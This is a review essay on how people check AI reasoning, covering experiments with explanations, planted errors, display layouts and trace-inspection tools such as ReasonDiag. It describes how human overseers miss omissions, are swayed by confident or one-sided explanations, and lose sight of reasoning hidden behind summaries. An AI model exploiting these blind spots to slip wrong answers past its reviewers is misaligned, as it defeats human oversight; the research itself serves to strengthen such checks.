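Suppose an AI's budget contains an error, and a user who would need half an hour to rebuild it will spend only ten minutes checking. An explanation changes the outcome only if it makes a useful check possible in under ten minutes. If she could rebuild the budget in five minutes, she would find the error without an explanation. If a mistake were serious enough to justify half an hour, she would rebuild the budget either way. This would account for explanations seeming to work in some experiments and fail in others, even when they were equally good.

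The table's middle row shows the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld (2023) warn about in *In Search of Verifiability*. It is easy to check and describes the AI's reasoning accurately, but it gives the officer no way to discover that the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld reviewed conflicting results on AI-advised decisions and concluded that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's prediction. Making a model easier to interpret, or spelling out its reasoning, does not by itself let a person do this.

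They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Mazes are an exception, because anyone can trace a route and see whether it reaches the exit. Maze experiments can therefore show that explanations *can* reduce overreliance, but they are a poor guide to how often this will happen. Judging skin conditions is closer to the usual case. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions with help from an AI. Written explanations from a language model swayed the lay participants even when the explanations were wrong. People without medical training have little to check such explanations against.

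Fok and Weld distinguish between judging overreliance by how a decision turned out and judging it by whether the person's strategy was sensible. An officer who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be using her time well, but she will still pass the application with the excess overheads. A researcher who counts accepted mistakes is judging her by the outcome. To say whether she should have opened the costs branch, the researcher would also need to know how often the system is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

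Their argument implies that splitting an answer into a reasoning tree helps if the leaves are things the judge can verify, such as a registration number she can check against a public register. The short quotes that Ought's judges saw often didn't meet that standard.

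## Showing a summary, fuller reasoning or none

A display that lets judges choose what to open needs to work better than simpler displays, where the designer sets how much reasoning everyone sees. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare fixed amounts of reasoning. Most use a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or along with its answer.

### No reasoning, one reason or three

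Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from one to five for education and experience, and participants could learn from ten past hiring decisions. They decided whether to hire each candidate, saw an AI system's recommendation and then decided again. They earned $0.075 for each correct decision, with a formula determining which were correct.

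After 20 candidates, participants also got a score for personality fit, which had more weight in the formula than either of the other scores. The researchers told them that the AI never had this score, so participants now had a good reason to overrule it more often.

One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups also saw either one paragraph of reasoning or three.

| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
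|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the participant knew the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once participants had the personality score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact about the candidate. The effect was about four percentage points, and three reasons raised agreement no more than one did.

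The smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because a gain can shrink if people finish worse or if they start better. The researchers report that reasoning modestly raised accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, so some of the difference between the groups may come from that better start.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced far more reasoning than participants could reasonably read, so the researchers had a model condense it even for the longest version. Their prompt asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the model were still working out what to do. The short version kept only one of these reasons. In one example, a candidate had the lowest score for education and a middling one for experience. The first reason was that the company had rejected someone with more education and the same experience. The second was that it had hired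 people with so little education only if they had the highest score for experience, and the third was that the candidate resembled others it had turned down.

All three paragraphs support the same verdict. Raw reasoning often contains doubts and changes of direction that might have shown participants the recommendation was shaky, but the prompt was written to produce only supporting arguments. The experiment therefore compares no argument for the AI's answer with a short one and a slightly longer one. People who read the raw reasoning might have been more sceptical, or might have given up on reading it.

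### Which errors people notice

The AI's reasoning left out the personality score, but the researchers had announced that it would. Usually nobody tells the judge what the AI has left out.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people notice such gaps. They took 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, from a collection that labels behaviour as morally acceptable or unacceptable. A model wrote a sound step-by-step argument about each scenario. The researchers left some of the arguments alone and planted one of three errors in the others:

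- **Omission:** they removed a premise or step that the conclusion needed.
- **Contradiction:** they made one part of the argument conflict with another.
- **Hallucination:** they added a detail that was not in the picture or the text.

Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases. Each of the 800 participants then read one argument. They said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

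| Argument | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Missed the error and relied heavily on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who reported no error and gave a rating of at least five for agreement or trust.

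Omissions were by far the hardest error to notice. When an argument was missing a necessary step, 39.4% of participants reported an error, but 15.5% also did so when the argument had no errors. Removing a step therefore raised the share by only 24 points, while the other two errors raised it by more than 50.

People both missed the error and relied heavily on the AI about twice as often with omissions as with contradictions. This seems to be because people miss omissions more often, not because an argument with a gap is especially persuasive. Among people who missed the error, about 45% relied heavily on the AI when the error was an omission, 47% when it was a contradiction and 39% when it was a hallucination (calculated from the published percentages).

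People who missed an error rated the AI almost as highly as people who had read a sound argument. Their average agreement was 4.08 and their average trust 3.12, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 for people who noticed the error. But disagreement may have led people to notice the error, rather than the reverse, because someone who dislikes a verdict has more reason to look for a fault in the argument.

Moral questions are also a hard test, as Park and colleagues intended. A grants officer can compare the AI's subquestions with the foundation's rules, but these participants had no such list. Some may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to state, which wouldn't be a mistake.

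People also reported errors less often when the arguments were worded confidently. They reported an error in 40.5% of the arguments that used confident words such as "definitely", 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of those that used hedges such as "might", though their agreement and trust hardly changed. The error figures appear to include arguments with no planted error, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as the detection of real errors. Still, the result fits the worry that a firm "yes" beside the costs branch would discourage the grants officer from opening it.

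Like people, the six AI models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers often missed omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. The instructions made a large difference. In a comparison of three prompts, a general request to look for errors caught 31% of omissions and a prompt that described the types of error caught 79%, both with false alarms on 20% of the sound arguments. Asking specifically about omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound arguments.

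### Omissions in a tree that opens node by node

Park and colleagues' participants could see the whole argument and still missed six in ten omissions. Someone who opens a reasoning tree one branch at a time would probably miss more.

Opening more nodes does not reveal an omission, such as the AI system's failure to check for a safeguarding policy in the grant example. In a partly opened tree, such a gap also looks like a closed branch. An officer who reads all 13 nodes might notice that none mentions a safeguarding policy. If she has opened eligibility and costs but not documents, she may reasonably assume that the documents node covers it. A judge can also miss a contradiction by opening only one of the two conflicting nodes.

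The judge therefore has to look for omissions where the tree splits, asking whether the subquestions would settle the question above them if every answer were correct. This is difficult even for people who see the whole split, as Ought found when its judges overlooked missing evidence in most of the false claims they accepted. A display could make it easier by always listing the title of every branch at a split, including closed ones. The officer could then compare the list with the foundation's rules before using any of her budget on details. None of these experiments tested such a display.

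### Plain steps or a list of subproblems

A designer who shows everyone all the reasoning still has to decide how to lay it out. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people recruited in university classes. The problems were arithmetic questions, factual questions and logic puzzles. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the examples.

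One format showed only the answer. The table leaves it out because the task was to find the faulty step, and an answer alone has no steps.

| Format | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the faulty step | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Steps from the most common of several answers | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then the steps | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
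| A list of subproblems, solved in order | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The list of subproblems is the format closest to a reasoning tree. Participants found the faulty step in it nearly as often as in plain steps, but they also raised more false alarms than with any other format. More participants chose it than any other format when asked which best helped them find where an error was, so a user survey alone would have favoured the format with the most false alarms.

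The differences are less certain than the percentages suggest. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and only some of those examples were free of errors. The gap in false alarms between plain steps and subproblems is at most six or seven answers. The formats also differed in length and wording. The reasoning averaged fewer than four steps, so a better structure had little to organise. A tree might help more with an argument that is too long to read in full.

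Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, participants' agreement was 0.30 for plain steps and 0.19 for the list of subproblems. If people who can see a whole short argument disagree about which step matters most, judges who can open only a few nodes will probably open different ones, and some will choose badly.

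### A source passage or an explanation of it

The bottom level of a reasoning tree can show the evidence itself or a model's account of it. The two had very different effects in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026). The 162 participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search algorithm picked as the best matches for the AI's answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

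| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught, about | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted, about | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

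The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the third group, which read explanations, reached its score by accepting nearly every answer. That works fairly well when 70% of the answers are right. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have judged about 69% of the answers correctly and those with paragraphs about 82%.

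The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage, however. The researchers' prompt told the model to justify the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Sometimes the model explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. But participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they trusted the explanations as if they came from a checker. An explanation from a model told to look for mistakes might have helped them much more.

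Si and colleagues (2024) had already found in a fact-checking experiment that people were more likely to believe a false claim when a language model's explanation supported it. Irons and colleagues suggest trying explanations that argue both for and against an answer. Earlier work indicates that such explanations may reduce this problem without removing it.

People who relied on paragraphs from the source wrongly rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. All three groups did about equally well on simple details such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations and seemed to do slightly better than people with paragraphs, though the second difference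 could be chance. A short passage is good evidence for a fact it contains, but a summary of an article's main finding may depend on several parts of the text.

### An explanation with the evidence one click away

Participants who read the model's explanations in that experiment couldn't see the article, but in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), everyone could read the AI's sources. The 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Next to each verdict were two closed boxes, and clicking a box revealed a document that the AI had used. Some participants saw only the verdict and how certain the system was, while others also read an explanation of either the verdict or the certainty.

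In the study, having an explanation made participants less likely to open all the documents. Of those without one, 83% did, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues think the explanations often gave people enough to decide on. The study can't show whether documents work better than explanations, because every group had the documents.

Opening fewer documents did not measurably make people rely on wrong verdicts more often. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. When the verdict was wrong, they used it 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the certainty. These differences were not statistically significant. This may be because the explanations quoted the documents, so people could immediately check any quotation they doubted. "Do more research" was also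 an easier choice than declaring a claim true or false, so it may have appealed to people who had noticed a problem but were unsure what it meant.

Nearly everyone opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people opened sources when they had to follow links to outside websites. The boxes took less effort to open, and there were only two for each claim. In early trials, people had become so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider its verdict and added a five-minute limit. A judge facing forty closed branches might be much less thorough, and a persuasive overview above them would give her another reason to leave them closed.

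### What products show

Many people who use AI products can see only a summary of the model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interface for inspecting reasoning. The paper reports that in March 2026 the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

Developers who build software on these models use a separate channel, the API, and may get something different. According to the list, xAI returns no readable reasoning there, while OpenAI and Google return summaries. The list also shows Anthropic returning raw reasoning for Claude Opus 4, but this looks like a mistake, because Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models describes a summary.

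Anthropic has since become more restrictive. Its developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model summarises the reasoning, and the newest models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Several of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, and that the summaries preserve the key ideas.

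The researchers wrote the condensed arguments in the hiring experiment to imitate the summaries these products show. A reader who notices a gap in a summary can't tell whether the model skipped the step or the summary left it out, and has no fuller reasoning to open. For these products to offer a navigable display, the model would need to write an argument for the reader, with its sources attached, as part of the answer.

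## Stepping through solutions to maths problems: an experiment with 125 students

The experiments with fixed displays mostly varied how much reasoning people saw. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed its layout and how much control the reader had over it. They asked undergraduates at two American universities to check worked solutions to school maths problems. Students who used displays with buttons for moving through the steps caught more mistakes than those who read ordinary text. Because of the study's design, this result is only limited evidence for letting judges control what they see.

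### Four displays of the same solution

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems for pupils aged about 8 to 14. In an invented example, a baker makes four trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of six, which she sells for £2 each. How much does she earn from the bags? The answer is £6, but a faulty solution might run as follows.

1. She makes 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
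2. She sells 36 rolls, which leaves 48 − 36 = 12.
3. These fill 12 ÷ 6 = 2 bags.
4. The bags earn 2 × £2 = £4.

The arithmetic is right throughout, but step 2 uses 36 where the problem says 30. Each student saw solutions in one of four displays:

- **Plain text:** the problem, the steps as paragraphs and the final answer.
- **Step-by-step text:** the same steps as separate blocks, which appear one at a time as the student presses a button.
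- **Code-like:** each step as a line of simplified computer code, such as "left = rolls − sold", beside a panel that tracks the value of each quantity.
- **Graph:** a diagram that runs from left to right, with boxes for the quantities and lines for the operations that connect them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, first put each solution into a common format that labelled its facts, steps and calculations. A model then fitted this material into a fixed template for each of the four displays, so the same reasoning, with the same mistake, could appear in all of them.

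### Ten solutions, nine of them wrong

Zhou and colleagues deliberately used nine kinds of mistake, which match a list drawn up for testing AI systems in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They include wrong calculations, wrong units, invented facts, steps that contradict each other, values that don't match the problem, like the 36 rolls, and missing steps. There were 50 solutions with each kind of mistake and 50 correct ones, all with four to seven steps.

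The researchers randomly assigned 129 students to the four displays. They excluded four who averaged less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per solution, which left 125, or about 31 per display. Each student judged ten solutions, one correct and nine that each had a different kind of mistake. If students thought a solution was wrong, they also typed the number of the faulty step. They had no time limit and could move back and forth within a solution, but they couldn't change a verdict after submitting it.

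| | Plain text | Step-by-step text | Code-like | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Named the faulty step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, students did significantly better with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, both at reaching the right verdict and at naming the faulty step. For the step-by-step text, the differences were only just significant (p = 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for the faulty step). Verdict scores did not differ significantly among the interactive displays, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than text with buttons.

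### Rejecting everything would have scored 90%

A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%. All four groups scored below that, so the verdict scores alone can't show how well students told good solutions from bad ones.

The scores limit how many errors each group could have caught. The plain-text students must have caught 71% of the wrong solutions if they accepted every correct one, and 82% if they rejected every correct one. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the students who used the graph, so they caught more errors than the plain-text students, however they judged the correct solutions. The ranges for step-by-step text (78% to 90%) and code (81% to 92%) overlap with the range for plain text.

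Naming the faulty step is the better measure, because a student who marked every solution wrong and guessed the step would be right only 14% to 25% of the time, given that the solutions had four to seven steps. The gap between plain text and the graph is also wider here, at 19 points against 12. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages cover all the wrong solutions or only those a student had marked as wrong. In the second case, the graph students still did better, naming the faulty step in 72% to 81% of all wrong solutions, compared with about half for the plain-text students.

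We know much less about false rejections because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 verdicts per display. If 80% of those verdicts were right, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. A display that made students more suspicious of every solution could have done well in this experiment and still led people to reject too many correct answers in ordinary use.

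Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but say a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, nine right and nine wrong, which would have tired the students. They had designed the ten solutions to take 20 to 30 minutes. But at the speed the students actually worked, 18 would have taken less than 20 minutes.

Real users also see far fewer errors. Li and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered 97% of GSM8K problems correctly. Someone checking its work would see about three wrong answers in a hundred and have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The students saw one error after another. If that made them look harder, as a visible failure seemed to do for Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, the students may have done better with all four displays than they would have when checking a reliable system.

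### One test statistic for three outcomes

Before comparing displays in pairs, Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and checks whether the groups differ overall. A larger value of the test's statistic, H, is stronger evidence of a difference. The paper prints the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, naming the faulty step and time.

Three different sets of measurements would almost never give the same H to two decimal places. At least two of the three results are probably copying mistakes, and the paper doesn't show which one, if any, is right. This barely weakens the findings on verdicts and faulty steps, because the pairwise tests have their own statistics, which differ between the two measures.

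The result for time is harder to believe. The average times differ by at most seven seconds, while the standard deviation within each group is between 36 and 41 seconds, and no pairwise difference was significant. The safest reading is that the interactive displays helped students find more errors without measurably changing how long they took.

### Four changes at once

The interactive displays shared several features that the plain text lacked:

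1. **Two panels**, with the problem on the left and the reasoning on the right.
2. **A problem summary** under the problem, which lists the important quantities and their values.
3. **Colours**, with each quantity keeping the same colour in the problem, the summary and the steps.
4. **Playback buttons** for moving forwards and backwards through the steps.

Any of these features could have produced the gain. In the baker's problem, the summary would list "rolls sold: 30" while the student was reading a step that subtracts 36. A student with plain text would have to find the number in the problem. Having the evidence next to the claim would help even if the student couldn't control the display. The experiment didn't include a group with the panels, summary and colours but no buttons, which would have separated the effect of control from the effect of the display.

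Zhou and colleagues write that every interactive display except the code-like one showed the reasoning one step at a time, although students could still use buttons to run through the code. Students with the code-like display named the faulty step about as often as those with step-by-step text (80.1% and 79.3%), so revealing the steps one by one doesn't seem to be necessary for the gain. This is a weak test, though, because code differs from prose in other ways too.

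The students' opinions can't settle whether stepping through a solution helped. Asked whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, 97% of those with the graph gave a neutral or positive rating, compared with 82% for step-by-step text and 57% for code. But the graph also got the highest or nearly the highest ratings for the panels, the summary and the colours, so students may have rated the stepping well because they liked the display as a whole.

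### Reading at one's own pace and choosing what to read

Stepping through a solution differs from opening part of a reasoning tree. Students could choose when the next step appeared and whether to go back, but those who kept pressing the forward button saw every step. By contrast, a judge with an inspection budget has to leave some branches closed, and her success depends on which ones.

If stepping helps, it is probably because stopping after each step makes people consider steps they would skim in a block of text. Selective opening, by contrast, saves effort by letting people skip steps. Evidence that people catch more errors when they read each step carefully is therefore, if anything, a reason to worry that they will miss errors in the steps they skip.

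Zhou and colleagues suggest that the buttons and summaries let students focus on the relevant steps without reading the whole explanation. Their software recorded every click on play, pause, forward and back, so they could have checked this, but they report no analysis of the clicks. Some students may have stopped as soon as they found a mistake. Stopping early would save a little time, but it is easier than deciding in advance where a mistake is likely to be.

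With a small change, the experiment could test how well students choose which steps to check. The display could list a short title for each of the six steps and let the student open only three. Three steps picked at random would include the faulty one half the time, so students would show some skill at choosing if they opened it more often than that. The limit would have to be enforced, because the solutions are so short that almost anyone would otherwise open every step.

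The students could also have done the sums themselves. Zhou and colleagues argue in an appendix that this suits their purpose, since checking a solution is a different task from producing one, and they compare the students to programmers reviewing other people's code. That is reasonable for testing a display. But a student who solves the baker's problem, gets £6 and sees £4 on the screen knows the solution is wrong before reading any of the steps. The people researchers design supervision methods for often can't check an answer this way. Zhou and colleagues expect their designs to work for spreadsheets and medical diagnosis too, but they didn't test either.

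### The nine kinds of mistake

In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare the displays separately for each kind of mistake. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference, although the interactive displays usually had somewhat higher scores. They conclude that the benefit isn't limited to a few kinds of mistake.

The data can't show which kinds of mistake each display helps students catch. Each student saw each kind of mistake once, so a comparison for any one kind has only about 31 verdicts per display. With groups of that size, a display would have to beat plain text by roughly 20 points for the difference to be significant, and the largest overall gap was 12. The same results could come from a modest gain on every kind of mistake or from a large gain on two or three and none on the rest.

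Results on missing steps would be especially useful, since omissions were the hardest errors to notice in Park and colleagues' study of moral arguments. In the baker's problem, a solution with a missing step might go straight from 48 rolls to 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags, leaving out the rolls the baker sold. The student has to type the number of a faulty step, but this fault lies between two steps. A student who notices the gap might still type the wrong number, so the score for naming the faulty step may understate how well students spot missing steps.

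Some planted errors may also have been poor test items. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that each contained one mistake of a chosen kind. Three people checked 180 of the results and found that 92.5% met the requirements. If the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were about as good, around one in 13 of the wrong solutions had a mistake that was unclear, of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. That would lower the scores for every display.

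AI systems could already do this task fairly well. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 found the first wrong step in 84% of faulty GSM8K solutions, about the same as the students with the graph, though the students checked different solutions. The 84% figure comes only from faulty solutions, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Across their four tasks, GPT-4 did worst on wrong calculations and missing steps. A person with a calculator would easily catch a wrong calculation but might not notice a missing step.

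### Follow-up work in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Lim and colleagues cite it, but they compared static formats, so they tested neither the buttons nor the stepping. Their results raise doubts about whether plain text is as poor a format as the experiment suggested. Their participants nearly always found the faulty step in plain reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues' plain-text group found it only about two thirds of the time. Lim and colleagues' participants also rated plain steps the easiest format to understand, whereas Zhou and colleagues' students gave plain text the lowest ratings for understanding and satisfaction.

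Part of the difference probably comes from the task. Lim and colleagues planted only two kinds of mistake, wrong calculations and wrong premises. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without. Anyone who had already read a correct version could compare it with a faulty one, which a person checking a single answer can't do.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) was a cleaner test of the graph. It gave 204 people online either a graph or text with the same content. A language model wrote an argument as claims with reasons for and against them, and the researchers produced both versions from it. The text had headings and bullet points, so the graph wasn't being compared with an unbroken block of prose. Each participant answered 15 puzzles, saw the model's reasoning after each one and could then change their answer. In five of the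 15, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

The researchers counted false acceptances and false rejections separately, and the graph's effect depended on the type of puzzle. On word-based logic puzzles, people with the graph accepted wrong answers about 14 points less often than people with text. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the gap was 20 points. On visual pattern puzzles, people with the graph rejected right answers about 19 points more often and were worse at replacing wrong answers with right ones. Wang and colleagues think that a diagram of logical steps suits an argument in words but draws attention away from a picture that people need to check. School maths problems are closer to the logic puzzles, so the graph itself may have contributed to Zhou and colleagues' result.

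People using the graph could also expand and collapse branches of the argument, which is closer to selective opening than using playback buttons. They rated this the most helpful of four features, at 5.66 out of 7. But everyone with the graph had this feature, so the experiment can't show whether it helped anyone catch an error. The ratings are a poor guide to this, because people were less satisfied with the graph on the logic puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where it did harm.

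## Tree and graph views of long reasoning traces

The maths solutions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had four to seven steps. A model trained to reason at length before answering can write hundreds, including false starts, second thoughts and repeated checks. Researchers call this text a *reasoning trace*. Three research groups have built tools, called Hippo, ReTrace and ReasonDiag, that let people open a trace in parts. People liked all three, but the developers' studies don't show that people catch more wrong answers with them than with plain text.

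### Grouping steps by topic, stage or dependence

Each tool uses a second language model to restructure what the first one wrote. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which groups the text by topic. If someone asks where to travel for spring break, beach destinations might become a node, with famous resorts and quieter beaches below it.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) numbers the lines of a trace and uses a model to sort them into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on an answer. The phases divide into 12 smaller kinds of activity, such as "first answer", "pausing to rethink" and "abandonment". The model also writes a one-sentence summary of each part.

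ReasonDiag, by Chen and colleagues, links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. Of the three trees, only this one resembles the grant example, where a wrong leaf undermines the answer above it. In Hippo, a mistake about one resort doesn't make the topic above it false. In ReTrace, opening a block shows more of the text it summarises, and the reader has to work out which claims depend on which.

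| | Hippo | ReTrace | ReasonDiag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups steps by | Topic | Stage of the work | Which step relies on which |
| Overview | A tree of topics | Four summaries | A row of steps, with suspect ones in red |
| Deepest level | The reasoning text, which users can edit | The original lines | The original sentences, with the reasons for any flag |
| Model that restructures the trace | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
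| People in the main study | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Comparison with plain text | Yes | Yes | No |

### Hippo: people kept the tree open

Hippo builds its tree while the user watches, finishing one branch before starting the next. An early version paused at every node for confirmation, but users quickly lost patience. The later version pauses only where GPT-4o judges that the user's input would help, for instance when the trace contains a question about the user's budget. Users can answer or skip the question, and can edit, delete, add or regenerate nodes. Hippo then gives the edited reasoning to the original model, DeepSeek-R1, which uses it to write the answer.

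When users point at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights nodes with similar meaning, so a highlighted node may not have contributed to the sentence.

Pang and colleagues had 16 people use both Hippo and a plain version of the reasoning that they could also edit. Participants considered whether to step in when ageing parents mismanage their money, and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food.

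| Rating (1–7) | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Caution in reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

All the differences except the one in caution were statistically significant. Seven people were more cautious with Hippo, seven less cautious and two equally cautious. One participant said that after working through the reasoning, they trusted the answer to match their feedback.

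Pang and colleagues claim in their abstract that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations, but their experiment didn't test this. They planted no errors, and the dilemmas have no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether the extra confidence was justified.

Hippo also lets users collapse a branch into a short summary. No participants did this while the tree was growing, and only three did it afterwards. Participants said they preferred to see every step. One suggested showing only the top level at first and letting people expand it, which would be closer to a navigable display. In a later case study, a financial analyst collapsed each branch as it appeared, so people may use the feature more on material they need to organise for work.

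### ReTrace: easier reading and easy questions

ReTrace has two layouts. One fills the screen with a block for each phase, and clicking a block reveals smaller blocks and then the original lines. The other is a timeline on which longer phases take up more space. Felder and colleagues compared both with plain text. Their 18 participants read three traces, one in each display, and answered the same questions about every trace.

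| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found where the model became confident in its answer | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
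| Workload (0–100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The summary scores, estimation errors, and workload and ease ratings are medians. Workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with plain text, and participants found the timeline significantly easier. Time did not differ significantly. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the new layouts.

Both layouts show the share of checking on the screen, which makes the huge gain in estimating it less impressive. Finding where the model became confident is closer to finding a faulty step, since readers had to locate one event in a long text. The timeline did worse than plain text on this task, though the sample is too small to conclude much.

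The study also provides little evidence about how well readers catch wrong answers. Felder and colleagues describe no planted errors, and they attribute the high scores in all three displays to how easy the answers were to verify. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to judge the model's total. Most adults can work out the total without reading the trace.

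The traces were still long. Checking or refinement made up about 65% of the steps in the trace about Natalia and 88% in a trace about the number of years between two events. Some readers trusted the model less after seeing so much hesitation and self-checking, but most said that following its reasoning made them more confident.

### How ReasonDiag finds suspect steps

With Hippo and ReTrace, users decide for themselves where to look for mistakes. ReasonDiag looks for mistakes first and marks what it finds:

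1. It splits the trace into sentences and labels each one by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.
2. It sets aside sentences that contain nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach".
3. For each remaining sentence, GPT-5 picks out the earlier steps it relies on.
4. A fact-checking program called Loki breaks the claims into smaller queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence.
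5. GPT-5 translates each step and its premises into formal logic. A program called Z3 then tests whether the step follows from those premises.

Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It wrongly recalls the launch year as 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The fact check can catch the error in the date. The subtraction passes the logic check because it follows from the date, but its result is still wrong because the date is wrong.

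ReasonDiag draws red arcs from a faulty step to the later steps that depend on it. In a more detailed view, a step that passes its own checks but relies on a faulty one appears as a green circle with a red outline. Clicking a flagged step reveals the evidence or premises behind the flag. Users can also filter steps by role or importance to the final answer.

### Seven flags in ten are false alarms

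Chen and colleagues tested the flags on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had marked as right or wrong. They also asked GPT-5 to judge each sentence directly, using a simple prompt from earlier research.

| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 with the simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong steps flagged | 80% | 66% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 31% | 43% |

These are averages across the traces. At these rates, if a trace had 100 checkable steps and ten were wrong, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 steps, including eight of the errors. The simple prompt would flag about 15, including six or seven errors. A reader who opened 26 steps at random would come across two or three errors. The flags are therefore a much better guide than chance, provided the reader can tell a real error from a false alarm.

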